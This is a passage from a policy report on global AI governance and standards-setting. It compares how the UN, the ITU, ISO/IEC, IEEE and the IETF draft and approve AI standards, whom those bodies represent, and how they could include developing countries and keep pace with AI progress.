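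In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A delegation that speaks for its government may therefore miss what researchers or consumer groups in the same country consider most urgent.

Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of AI governance. The meeting produced no rules, which is unsurprising for a forum meant for discussion. EJIL: Talk! found little agreement on human rights or basic principles, but it identified wider access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, as a recurring theme in the statements that could lead to real commitments.

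At the Brookings meeting, more than one expert thought the Dialogue in Geneva had given governments from the Global South their first real opportunity to influence global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate ends with that session. The UN advisory body had recommended two meetings a year, at which governments would also share information about serious AI incidents.

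*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already found that UN-centred work on AI had few concrete results, partly because countries in the Global South were building their own regional frameworks. The Geneva meeting does not overturn that judgment. But the universal route also includes technical committees, which have produced more than the political meetings. ISO/IEC 42001 came from a committee that any national body could join. In March 2025, the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build other products.

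### A commission without civil society

The ITU also helped launch an AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026. Its members, about 44 in all, include the leaders of Rwanda, Estonia and Nigeria, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the commission has no members from civil society or universities. An open letter to the ITU's secretary-general protested that AI governance "cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives".

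One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, argued that groups working with vulnerable people often hear about harm first. For example, a charity that helps migrants may learn that a translation system is ruining asylum applications long before a minister or chief executive.

In the commission's defence, it cannot make rules, and its main task is to extend access to technology, which requires public money and corporate investment. But it is also meant to build trust, and groups that criticise the companies could help it learn why people distrust them. The dispute shows that a body can include leaders from several continents and still leave out the people most likely to report its failures.

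### What developing countries asked for

Developing countries called for a greater say in AI governance at the UN in September 2026. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that they should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to create. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, also quotes Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, as saying that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

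These speeches show demand for influence, but they don't show how many countries would pay experts to exercise it. The word "adequately" matters because a right to vote on a finished draft would probably not satisfy Wagner. Her complaint also applies to universal bodies if a few delegations write most of the text.

At a conference in Doha in November, 179 ITU member states agreed by consensus on priorities that include supporting international AI standards and helping developing countries build AI skills, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). The standards are meant to make information and communication technologies more efficient and resilient. This goal is fairly uncontroversial, which may explain why so many governments could agree on it.

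### Rivalry and the choice of forum

The United States, China and the EU are promoting different approaches to AI. According to Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, the American strategy is based on private enterprise and alliances among democracies, while China emphasises state control and works through multilateral forums. Just Security says China presents itself as a champion of multilateralism in opposition to American export controls and dominance. The EU has relied more on binding law.

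Each of them uses both small groups and universal bodies when it suits them. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative on chip, AI and rare-earth supply chains that had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. It also signed the New Delhi declaration, and an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, runs the ITU. Member states re-elected her in November with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026).

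China is prominent in the ITU's work on AI testing and has also promoted its own organisation. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Experts at the Brookings meeting noted that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones. The EU defended human rights in Geneva and joined Pax Silica. It writes its own standards in bodies where most of the world has no vote.

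Governments and companies can therefore take a proposal to whichever forum is most likely to accept it. Suppose a country wants a standard for checking the identity of AI agents. In ISO it has to persuade national standards bodies, many of which rely on industry experts, while in the ITU it deals with governments directly. If it expects to lose in both, it can agree on a standard with its allies. A software company in Vietnam might then have to build two versions of its agent to reach customers both in those allied countries and elsewhere.

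Experts at the Brookings meeting thought countries might split over standards for AI agents. But companies and governments in different political blocs can share commercial interests. According to Stokel-Walker, the Chinese companies Huawei and China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments all support a new ITU group on verifying agents' identities.

Rivalry weakens universal bodies because any powerful member can prevent a clear agreement. Baerbock said that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", and Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, also said consensus had become much harder. In the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to any deal with China on slowing AI development, because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". His objection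 applies less to a shared test method, because an American laboratory can run a published test on a Chinese model that anyone can download, without trusting the company that made it. The objection still applies when a company keeps its model secret.

Like-minded groups can stall too, because they move quickly only while their members agree. The EU has passed a law to control AI's risks, while Trump has dismissed concerns about those risks as a "hoax". An American delegation that shared his view could block a safety standard in the G7 as effectively as China could in the ITU.

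Smaller countries can gain from the competition. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, *Trung Quốc kêu gọi lập luật chơi AI toàn cầu* (2026), lists it among the signatories of China's new organisation. Kazakhstan can seek chips from one side and training from the other. But every forum requires staff, and a ministry with two AI specialists cannot prepare properly for the ITU, ISO, the Global Dialogue and two rival alliances. As forums multiply, small countries may therefore lose influence even though they are invited to more of them.

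### Drafting by a few, adoption by all

In a mixed arrangement, a small group would draft a standard, and a universal body would revise and adopt it. JTC 1 already does something similar with industry specifications, such as the one for radio tags. Countries could submit their own drafts in the same way.

Suppose Brazil, Canada, Japan, Kenya and South Korea want a standard for AI agents that make payments. Their experts spend six months drafting a method for developers to test whether an agent follows a customer's spending limit. Banks in the five countries try it out. One of the national standards bodies then proposes the standard to ISO and attaches the draft, the trial results and the objections the group rejected.

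Other countries may see a problem that the five missed. In Indonesia, for example, several members of a family might share one phone and one payment account, so the agent has to know whose limit applies. Indonesia's experts could propose an extra test, which the committee might add. If it refuses, Indonesia can look for allies. Under ISO's voting rule, seven votes against will stop a draft that 20 countries support. The drafting group therefore has a reason to listen if enough other countries have studied the text well enough to vote.

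The main danger is that the universal body simply approves what the small group has decided. The trials in this example would add to the usual advantage of a first draft, because the five countries' banks would already have built software around it. The group should submit the text while it is still easy to change and include countries with different kinds of users from the start. Outsiders could judge whether the universal body had really revised the text by counting the substantive changes that came from countries outside the group.

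The opposite danger is that the universal body removes a safeguard the drafting countries consider essential. They can reduce this risk by treating the international standard as a minimum. For chatbot records, a universal standard could specify how companies protect and delete them, while Canada and Germany keep their rules on police access in national law. People in countries without such laws would still lack that protection, but they would also lack it under a standard that only Canada and Germany used.

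Rival groups could also submit competing drafts to different standards bodies. The UN advisory body proposed an AI standards exchange that would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps. It would bring together standards bodies, companies, civil society and members of the UN's scientific panel. The register could show that ISO and the ITU were about to define the same term differently, though the exchange would have no power to stop them.

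The members of the drafting group do not have to share values. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the most useful small group may be the United States and China, because their companies build so many of the leading models. *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes technical exchanges on testing and risk assessment, without binding commitments, that could later grow into a wider international framework. The two governments are moving forward with a formal dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

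A test that both the United States and China accept would have a good chance of spreading, but the countries that adopt it would still need to be able to revise it. For example, American and Chinese experts might check whether a model can attack a large data centre but not whether it can attack the older computers that run a hospital in Bolivia. The two powers could use their test at home while a body representing all countries reviewed it, and the results would help Bolivia's experts show what the test had missed.

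## How can a standards body represent the people its standards affect?

A standards body can represent the people its standards affect by paying for their time, disclosing who employs its experts, and showing how outside comments changed the text. Several bodies already fund travel, hold meetings online or invite comments on early drafts. These measures have helped more people attend, but there is little evidence that they have changed what the standards require.

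### The WTO's six principles

In November 2000 the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles for developing international standards. The WTO's trade agreement gives such standards legal weight but does not name the organisations that may write them, so the committee described the procedures a qualifying organisation should follow. The principles could apply, for example, to a proposed standard for testing AI systems that score people for loans.

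- Transparency means announcing the project early, making drafts available and allowing enough time for written comments. A bank regulator in Senegal should hear about the loan standard before the experts have settled on a test.
- Openness means that the relevant bodies of every WTO member can join on equal terms and take part at every stage. Senegal's national body would have the same right to join as Germany's.
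- Impartiality and consensus mean that the process must not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and must try to reconcile conflicting views. A test that only one company's software could pass would probably breach this principle.
- Effectiveness and relevance mean that a standard should meet the needs of regulators and markets in different countries, keep up with science and, where possible, set a level of performance instead of prescribing a design. The loan test should also work where most borrowers have no bank account.
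- Coherence means avoiding work that duplicates another international body's. ISO would check whether the ITU was already writing a similar test.
- The development dimension means finding tangible ways to help developing countries take part, so that a shortage of money does not shut them out in practice.

*How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) calls this arguably the committee's most important decision in more than 20 years. It examines 260 regional trade agreements to see how far negotiators had taken up the principles. The WTO's Appellate Body also used the principles in the "dolphin-safe" tuna dispute to work out what an open standards body was.

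Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards organisation ASTM, argues that whether a standard is international depends on how it was developed, not on the name of the body that wrote it. This interpretation benefits ASTM because its members are individuals and organisations, not countries.

ISO/IEC (2019) published a guide that recommends practices for national bodies applying the principles in their own countries. A draft from ISO included an appeals procedure and an annex on categories of participants. A list of categories could help a national body notice whom it had failed to consult, such as borrowers when it had consulted only banks.

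### What neither the WTO nor the OECD requires

The WTO principles mainly protect countries and suppliers from unfair treatment by one another. Three of the OECD's five elements (guiding values, stakeholder engagement and international co-operation) cover more of what a borrower would care about.

The OECD and WTO texts are closest on international co-operation, since both call for open forums, consensus and standards that work across borders. On engagement, the OECD goes further by asking governments to involve many groups early, help them contribute and keep vested interests from dominating. Senegal could satisfy the WTO principles by sending a delegation made up only of bankers. The OECD also includes guiding values, which the WTO's list lacks, so a standard for tracking people across a city's cameras could follow all six WTO principles as long as every country had a fair chance to object.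 But the WTO principles are more exact about procedure, especially notices, comments and equal access.

Neither text requires a standards body to give affected people a vote, pay for their time or reveal who employs its experts. Neither sets a minimum turnout for each region or requires a record of what the comments changed. A committee could therefore comply with both and still hear from the same few companies as before.

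The three OECD elements can be turned into working rules that would narrow this gap. Some of the experience with such rules comes from outside AI, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical rules of the internet, and the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for certifying timber.

| OECD element | Working rule | Who has tried it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
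| Guiding values | Review each draft for its effects on human rights | Researchers linked to the IETF | Published guidelines, which drafters may ignore |
| Stakeholder engagement | Give each interest group a fixed share of the votes | Forest Stewardship Council | Wide use of its certificates, but Greenpeace left over uneven results |
| Stakeholder engagement | Make experts name whoever pays for their participation | IEEE | Participants know who funds whom; effect on standards unknown |
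| Stakeholder engagement | Let outsiders shape a draft before a committee starts work | NIST | More chances to comment early; effect on final standards unknown |
| International co-operation | Pay for delegates from developing countries | ITU | 71 of 162 requests granted in early 2025 |
| International co-operation | Keep a shared register of standards and projects | ISO, IEC, ITU, IEEE and partners | A public database since July 2025 |

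### Four ways of approving a standard

A rule that works in one standards body may not work in another, because the bodies give the final decision to different people.

| Body | Who decides | What approval normally requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National bodies, with one vote each | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| ITU | Governments, with companies also able to object to purely technical texts | No unresolved comments on a technical text, or no government opposed to a text with policy implications |
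| IEEE | Individuals or organisations that join the ballot | Votes from 75% of the ballot group, and 75% of those for or against in favour |
| IETF | Anyone who joins the discussion | "Rough consensus", as judged by the group's chairs |

A borrowers' association in Dakar that disliked the loan test would need a different strategy in each standards body. In ISO, it would have to persuade Senegal's national body to vote against the draft. Senegal's vote counts as much as Germany's but cannot block the draft alone.

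In the ITU, the association would go to its government. If the test had policy implications, that government could block it alone at the final meeting. Drafts do fail at this stage. In 2026, an ITU study group consulted governments on draft Q.5057 and did not approve it. The veto is valuable to a small country whose government listens to borrowers, but a government that wants to remove a privacy safeguard can use it too.

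The association could join an IEEE ballot directly, without its government's permission, if it paid a fee. IEEE normally limits each interest category to a third of the ballot group, which prevents lenders from outvoting everyone else. But because a draft needs 75% approval, either lenders or borrowers could block it if they held more than a quarter of the votes.

The IETF charges nothing to join its mailing lists and does not count votes. Under its guidance, five people may prevail over a hundred if the hundred offer no sound technical objection, so a company gains little by sending many employees. This helps a newcomer who finds a technical flaw in the loan test more than one who thinks the test is unfair. The discussion also favours people who write confidently in English and can follow long technical arguments by email.

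ISO and IEC's model has a practical advantage for standards about harm, because the national bodies that vote on a standard can also adopt it. But a national body's vote represents borrowers only if the body has consulted them. *A global standard for inclusive processes* (Nakonz, 2019) proposes an international standard for consulting people before a country sends its delegation. The standard would cover how to identify the affected groups, involve them and reach a decision. Governments that used it would earn a label, and a small monitoring body would publish how often each government used it.

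A label could be earned through paperwork alone, so the information behind it matters more. Each national body could attach a page to its vote listing the groups it invited, the groups that answered and any that disagreed with its position. Other countries would then know if Senegal had voted for the loan test after hearing only from banks.

### Balance and votes

The Forest Stewardship Council gives civil society far more power than any of the four bodies above. Its members vote in three chambers, for economic, social and environmental interests, and each chamber holds a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from the global North and members from the global South each hold half the votes. If a chamber had 60 northern members and 20 southern ones, a southern member's vote would count three times as much as a northern member's.

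Forest owners have certified well over 100 million hectares under the Forest Stewardship Council's rules, so sharing power with campaigners did not prevent adoption, but it did not guarantee good results either. Greenpeace International, a founding member, left in 2018 because it thought the scheme protected forests unevenly. Timber is also a favourable case for adoption because shoppers can look for a label that environmental groups support, whereas borrowers rarely choose a bank by the standard its credit-scoring software follows.

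A balance rule can apply to seats or to votes. On a national committee of 30 experts, for example, 18 might work for lenders or software companies. If the rule limited them to one-third of the seats and the other 12 members stayed, only six of the 18 could remain, and the committee would lose 12 engineers. If it limited them to one-third of the votes, all 18 could stay and share six votes. They could still explain how the software works, but they could no longer settle the country's position by themselves.

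The American National Standards Institute already limits each interest group to one-third of a committee's members for most domestic safety standards. Such limits work only if members are classified accurately. JTC 21's experience shows that a self-employed consultant can easily count as "independent", so the rule should classify people by who pays them.

The case for giving campaign groups their own votes in ISO is weaker. ISO would have to decide which groups qualify, and a company could quietly fund several of them. But comments alone are too easy to dismiss, as the campaigners who doubted the British and American pilot schemes pointed out.

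A right to delay a draft would give these groups some power without giving them a vote. If three liaison organisations from different interest categories objected in writing, the committee would have to hold a hearing and publish a response before the ballot. Borrower groups, consumer groups and trade unions could together force a hearing on the loan test, but they could not block the test if most countries still wanted it.

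### Paying for time

CEN-CENELEC's *Closing the Digital Standards Gap* cites a World Bank finding that low- and middle-income countries remain underrepresented in digital standards, particularly in fast-moving fields. Funding is one remedy. Several people told Roberts and Ziosi that academics and participants from the Global South need small, focused, ongoing grants, but Roberts and Ziosi found few such grants.

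The ITU has one of the largest support schemes for developing countries. According to *Bridging the Standardization Gap*, the ITU trains people in these countries to use the procedures, supports proposals for new work, and helps countries apply finished standards. The programme covers telecommunications generally, but Japan has paid for a project on AI standards skills in Asia and the Pacific.

According to the ITU, 288 people attended its training from January to March 2025. Delegates requested 162 fellowships between January and April and received 71, or 44%. Neighbouring countries can also prepare common positions in the ITU's 26 regional groups, eight of which are in Africa.

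These figures show that the programme reaches people and that many more want help, but not whether a delegate came back for a second meeting, proposed an amendment or persuaded a study group to accept it. Since requests outnumber fellowships, the ITU could award some fellowships by lottery and compare what the winners and losers contribute. The ITU announced an evaluation of the programme in August (ITU, 2026) and has filed a document on it for a meeting in January 2027.

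Lower fees have had a more visible effect on company membership. By March 2025, 77 small and medium-sized firms were taking part in ITU standards work at a reduced rate introduced in 2020. These firms join as associates, and the number of associates had risen by only 51 since 2019, so some of the 77 must have either replaced firms that left or switched from paying the full fee.

ISO trains delegates from developing countries, pays for some travel and arranges "twinning", in which an experienced national body shares a committee role with a newer one. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) reports that ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, presented developing countries' share of SC 42's membership as evidence of inclusion. However, those countries do not yet hold a similar share of the committee's officer posts.

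The EU's StandICT project pays European experts to work on international standards for digital technology. *StandICT2026.eu mid term review and achievements* reports that each call attracts more than 100 applications and that independent evaluators judge them. The process takes about 30 days, which helps applicants who have to book travel. The grants can help a small Portuguese firm keep up with a large German one, but they are for Europeans, so the association in Dakar needs another source of money.

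Travel also costs less than the delegate's time. Someone who spends five hours a week on a three-year project works 780 hours, or almost 20 weeks of full-time work. A fellowship for one week in Geneva leaves nearly all of that time unpaid. A better grant would pay the association for the whole project, so it could keep a trained delegate and replace her if she left. Companies could contribute to the fund, as long as they had no say in who received the money.

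### Online meetings and languages

Remote meetings save money, and most standards bodies now offer them. The ITU also provides machine translation of official meeting documents on demand and, where it can, training materials in its six official languages. With machine translation, a delegate from Senegal can read a proposal in French the day it appears.

Live discussion is harder to translate than written text. At the 2026 study group meeting that considered Q.5057, the ITU provided interpretation in six languages at the closing plenary and remote access to the other sessions. Delegates have usually finished debating the wording by the closing plenary. A body that can afford only a few hours of interpretation should provide it when the group chooses its test or hears objections.

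Online consultation also leaves out many of the people a delegate is supposed to represent. According to ITU's *Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2026), 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 94% in high-income countries. A web form about the loan test would miss most borrowers in the poorest countries, so a grant should also pay for local meetings and interviews.

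### Early drafts and free texts

NIST, the American government's standards and measurement institute, uses "zero drafts" to try to involve outsiders before a standards committee begins work. It gathers ideas from interested groups, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body. The first subjects included the documentation of AI models and datasets. Roberts and Ziosi recommend building such drafts into the formal process because they could broaden participation and save time.

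NIST's zero-draft pilot gathers input at the right time, since a proposal's first draft tends to set the terms of the debate. But NIST decides what goes into the draft, and American companies can reach it more easily than a borrowers' group in Dakar can. A committee that receives a zero draft should also get a list of the contributors and the suggestions NIST rejected. The pilot would be more representative if institutes from several countries wrote the drafts together.

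The UK's AI Standards Hub, run by the Alan Turing Institute with Britain's national standards body and measurement laboratory, offers training and a searchable catalogue alongside its consultation pilot. The combination is useful to a charity that has never heard of SC 42. Like NIST's scheme, the pilot would succeed if the comments it forwards changed a standard.

The AI Standards Exchange Database does a similar job internationally. ISO, IEC, the ITU and IEEE launched it with partners in July 2025, when it covered more than 700 AI standards and reports, including work in progress. Digital Watch reports that a steering committee drawn from the standards bodies oversees it and that they planned to add training in 2026. The association in Dakar could search the database for standards on finance and find the loan project while there was still time to comment, but it would not gain a right to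 read every draft or influence the work.

Standards bodies differ in whether they charge for access to their standards. The ITU and IETF publish their finished standards for free, and IEEE does the same for many of its standards on AI ethics. ISO and IEC sell most of theirs and use the income to support the standards system, which would need other funding if they made everything free.

The case for free access is stronger for drafts than for finished standards, because people can only comment on what they can read. Britain's national standards body already lets the public read and comment on drafts online during the enquiry. Other national bodies could do the same without making the finished standard free. When a law relies on a finished standard, the government should pay for public access to it.

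### Employers and amendments

IEEE requires participants to disclose their affiliations, including anyone who pays for them to take part, whereas JTC 21's code of conduct does nearly the opposite. Under IEEE's rule, a consultant must name both her own firm and the cloud-company client that covers her fees.

Disclosure is most useful when readers can connect it to an amendment. Suppose the loan test originally required lenders to report errors separately for rural and urban borrowers, and a later draft requires only an average. The change may be justified, since the rural samples may have been too small, but other members who know that a lender's employee proposed it have reason to ask for the sample sizes.

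ISO committees already use a standard form to record which national body made each comment, the clause it concerns, the change it proposes and the committee's response. Publishing these forms, with the commenters' employers added, would let outsiders check whether committees meet their existing duty to answer comments. If a committee received thousands of identical messages, a greater risk now that AI can write them, it could answer each argument once and say how many people made it.

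The published forms would also let readers distinguish influence from attendance. Suppose the committee accepts 80 of the 200 substantive amendments that companies propose to the loan test, and 10 of the 20 that civil society groups propose. The groups' higher success rate, 50% against 40%, suggests that the committee listens to them. But they account for only 10 of the 90 accepted amendments, or 11%, which suggests that they lack the staff to propose more.

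The number of accepted amendments can be a misleading measure of influence. Changing "should" to "shall" in a lending standard's clause on rural borrowers turns advice into a requirement, and may matter more than 50 amendments that clarify definitions. A reviewer would have to read the changes, judge which ones affect what lenders must do, and recognize that some proposals were rejected for good reason.

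### Minimum turnout by region

When many members abstain, as in the earlier ballot on hiring software, a standard can pass with little input from whole continents. A regional quorum would require, say, half the members from each region to vote for or against for the result to count. None of the four bodies compared above has such a rule.

A strict quorum would be a mistake. It would push committees to find out why a region was silent, but it would also let a few governments block a standard by staying away and could pressure overworked officials to vote on texts they had not read.

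A softer version would work better. If too few African members voted on the loan test, ISO would extend the ballot once, by eight weeks, and pay an independent expert to explain the draft to them. The result would then stand, and ISO would publish each region's turnout beside it. A regulator in Ghana who saw that only two African countries had voted would know to examine the test more carefully before adopting it.

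### Human rights review

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) brings together technology companies, investors, academics and human rights groups. Its *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) calls on standards bodies, as well as governments and companies, to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for possible violations early and acting to prevent them. Its examples of what can go wrong include biometric standards with no safeguards against bias and communication standards that make surveillance easier.

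Another of its examples is that some AI standards call for users to follow "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms. If the loan standard allowed lenders to examine a borrower's phone contacts wherever the law permitted it, certification would protect borrowers' privacy only in countries with strong privacy laws.

The IETF offers an example of how a review might work. In 2017, a research group linked to it published questions that engineers can use to check how a protocol affects privacy, free expression and other rights, and the group updated them in 2024. The questions are practical enough for a technical committee to use, but the reviews are optional, and engineers who already care about the subject are probably the most likely to ask for one.

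A standards body could require a short review when it approves a project and a fuller one before the public enquiry. Someone outside the drafting group would write each review, and the group would have to publish a reply. The reviewer should have no veto, because a veto would give one appointed expert more power than any country has in ISO.

Some governments would still object that human rights are a political matter. In the Seoul Statement, ISO, the IEC and the ITU promised to examine the connection between standards and human rights, and the ITU works with the UN's human rights office on it. But at the ITU's 2024 standards assembly, only 42 countries, about a fifth of the ITU's member states, supported a statement calling for a human rights-based approach. A review that refers to treaties a country has already ratified is more likely to survive this opposition than one that depends on the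 country accepting new values.

### Expertise and independence

A quota on drafting seats could replace people who understand the technology with people who do not, as engineers may fear. This is a good reason to apply balance rules to votes and hearings and leave the drafting open. Newcomers may also know things the engineers do not, such as that families in one district share a loan under one name, so the records describe the wrong borrower.

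Training on both sides can narrow the gap, but the many courses standards bodies already offer may not be enough. The people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed rarely mentioned them as a useful way to learn how the institutions work. Roberts and Ziosi suggest workshops designed for particular groups. It would also be easy to try pairing each newcomer with an experienced member from a different employer for the first few meetings.

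A target is less strict than a quota. The ITU aimed for women to make up 35% of participants at its 2024 assembly and reached 26%. The assembly went ahead and its decisions stood, but the shortfall was public. A committee could publish similar targets for consumer groups or regions. If it missed them year after year, the case for a binding rule would become stronger.

It is harder to keep governments from choosing compliant groups. In the UN system, a committee of member states recommends which non-governmental organisations should receive consultative status. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about 15 years for approval while India repeatedly sent it questions. If national governments filled the civil society seats on AI committees, some would nominate groups they had created or could close down.

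An open call with independent evaluators, like StandICT's, would make this harder. Applicants would disclose their funding and explain how they consult the people they speak for, and the evaluators would publish their reasons for each choice. Groups could apply directly to the international body, so a government could comment on an application but not block it.

Where no independent group can operate legally, a regional network or an organisation in exile might take the seat. It would have to show some connection with the people concerned, such as recent interviews with borrowers or the support of a local credit union. Otherwise a well-funded organisation in London could speak for people in Dakar who had never heard of it.

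## How can a standards body act early and keep pace with AI?

A standards body can use the OECD's two remaining elements, strategic intelligence and agile regulation, to start work before a technology settles, publish provisional texts, and quickly revise the parts of a standard that go out of date first. Most ways of saving time also reduce scrutiny, so a committee has to decide which parts of a standard need every country's vote.

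### AI progress during a standards project

An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. METR measures the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. The table shows how much that length would grow in 18 and 36 months at two steady rates close to those in METR's data.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 36 months |
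|---|---|---|
| 4 months | About 23-fold | 512-fold |
| 7 months | About 6-fold | About 35-fold |

Suppose a committee starts a 36-month project when agents can complete one-hour tasks. By the end of the project, agents could complete 512-hour tasks (about 13 weeks of full-time work) at the faster rate, or tasks of about 35 hours (less than one working week) at the slower rate. These figures are illustrative and not a forecast, since progress could slow down or speed up.

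How a 500-fold increase would affect a standard depends on the standard's content. A rule that a hospital must name the person responsible for each agent would still make sense, but a test built from one-hour tasks would be far too easy.

One SC 42 project is especially vulnerable to rapid change in AI because it classifies the methods and capabilities of AI systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) supported extending the project by nine months, to April 2027, over the United Kingdom's objection. The editors can keep the draft up to date, but the group still has to agree on how to classify each new capability.

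A subject could also spend six years or more in a committee before the final vote. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the 36-month limit excludes the time a committee spends studying a subject as a preliminary item, which can be 24 months, and the time laboratories spend comparing test results. A project may also get one extension of up to 12 months.

### Starting sooner

The preliminary stage is still useful because it lets a committee study an emerging technology before anyone can set target dates. The Directives also require every technical committee to describe emerging needs in its business plan. SC 42 holds workshops where developers, researchers, start-ups and oversight bodies discuss new trends, and it has started several projects as a result, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1.

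Workshops gather the views of only the people who attend, so a committee could also publish a yearly list of the subjects it considered, the evidence for each, and its reasons for starting work or waiting. A trade union in Manila might then learn that the committee had postponed work on AI agents that set shift schedules, and send evidence that warehouses were already using them.

Each proposal should also state the assumptions on which the standard depends. For example, a standard might rely on a nurse to approve every action a hospital's AI agent takes. This assumes the agent acts slowly enough for the nurse to review each action, which is true at ten actions an hour but not at ten a second. If the proposal states this assumption, the committee knows what to watch for and can reopen the standard when hospitals report that nurses are approving actions without reading them.

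The Directives already require a committee to cancel a project, or turn it into another kind of document, if it would finish so late that companies would adopt an alternative.

### Faster routes and what they give up

A committee can sometimes write a document that is quicker to produce than a full standard. ISO describes several kinds, and the procedures of ISO, IEC and the ITU offer other ways to save time.

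| Route | How it saves time | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | The committee publishes while methods are still changing | Full agreement, and normally a vote of every national body |
| ISO publicly available specification | One working group or outside organisation agrees on the text | Wider review |
| Fast-track adoption | An existing standard skips the usual drafting | Most countries' say in the early choices |
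| Workshop agreement | A workshop outside the committees agrees on the text | National representation |
| ITU focus group | Several organisations explore a subject before formal work begins | The status of a standard |
| Maintenance agency | A small appointed group updates a published standard | A national vote on each update |

The term "publicly available specification" has two meanings. ISO uses it for a provisional document that must become another kind of document or expire within six years. JTC 1 also uses it for its process of turning finished industry specifications into full international standards. This process needs more care because the resulting standards can matter in trade law.

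Fast-track adoption also starts from a finished text, which skips the stage at which a working group would normally prepare a draft, according to a chart in ISO/IEC's *Consolidated ISO Supplement* (2012). Roberts and Ziosi consider the JTC 1 and fast-track routes slow compared with AI development, even with the reduced scrutiny.

ISO publishes a technical specification for immediate use and collects feedback on it. It may later turn the specification into a standard, which requires a two-thirds majority of the participating members voting. A bank that must test an AI agent this year is better off with a provisional method than with none. But a provisional method can become permanent in practice once enough banks have built software around it.

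The ITU's focus groups start even earlier, before formal drafting. The ITU has used them with other UN agencies in health and disaster management. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) suggests that the ITU, ISO and IEC could form a joint group on AI to produce a reference architecture, a classification of risks and a framework for sandbox tests. This might keep them from writing rival definitions. A formal committee would still have to turn the group's work into a standard, so the whole process might not be any faster.

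Keeping pace also depends on how soon a committee revises what it has published. The 2026 Directives give every document a "stability date", by which the committee must confirm, revise or withdraw it. The date for a first edition can be up to five years away. Each later confirmation can last up to 12 years, with no limit on the number of confirmations. Under that rule, a standard confirmed in 2014 could have gone without another review until 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

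Committees may choose an earlier review date, and two years would be a sensible maximum wait for any AI standard that describes a test. But a revision goes through the normal stages, so an early review does not guarantee a quick change.

The Directives allow a maintenance agency to update text that needs frequent changes. The technical management board appoints the agency's members. A committee can also maintain a standard as a database. Both options suit a list of country codes much better than a limit on acceptable bias, because few people need a say in adding a country code.

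### Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour

Roberts and Ziosi would narrow the role of standards bodies. They distinguish standards, which guide rules and processes, from specifications, which set detailed technical requirements. Their use of "specification" is wider than ISO's because it includes documents from industry groups. A standard for shipping containers can give the dimensions and required performance and leave little else to specify. They argue that a standard for advanced AI cannot currently be this complete, because test methods change too quickly and some properties of a system appear only after people start using it.

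Roberts and Ziosi doubt that replacing the traditional standards bodies with newer organisations would work for AI, although the IETF's internet standards did win out over ISO's. Companies needed internet standards to connect their networks, but they usually need outside pressure to adopt standards about harm. The traditional bodies can help supply that pressure because governments already rely on them and they have established certification processes.

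The traditional standards bodies could instead use their faster routes more often or make deeper reforms. Roberts and Ziosi think this could weaken the consensus procedures on which the bodies' reputation rests, and that industry groups and AI safety institutes would still be faster.

They therefore propose that standards bodies concentrate on well-established, or "trailing-edge," problems and write management and process standards general enough to remain useful as the technology changes, as ISO has increasingly done since the 1990s. Safety institutes and industry groups would handle "leading-edge" problems, such as how to test the newest models, by writing detailed specifications that they could change often.

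The two kinds of organisation would form partnerships to keep their documents consistent, which would also make it harder for companies and governments to choose the easiest rules. MLCommons and another consortium, the Partnership on AI, already have liaisons with the ISO/IEC committees on AI. Links with the safety institutes appear weak.

### Who controls the detail?

The proposal is realistic about speed, but much of a standard's effect can depend on the details it leaves to other bodies. Suppose a standard requires developers to test whether medical AI agents reveal patients' records to strangers. Almost every country could support that. A safety institute in London then writes a specification with 1,000 attempts to trick the agent, all in English, and allows up to five leaks. An agent that is secure in English but leaks records in Swahili will pass. Tanzania could join the ISO committee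 and vote on the standard, but not on the test languages or the pass mark.

The faster organisations have a weaker claim to represent people like Tanzanian patients. Roberts and Ziosi note that these organisations work more closely with advanced AI companies than the traditional bodies do. This gives them knowledge that the committees lack, but an industry group has no mandate to speak for patients. A government institute has a better claim because it answers to ministers, but it can claim to represent only its own country's people.

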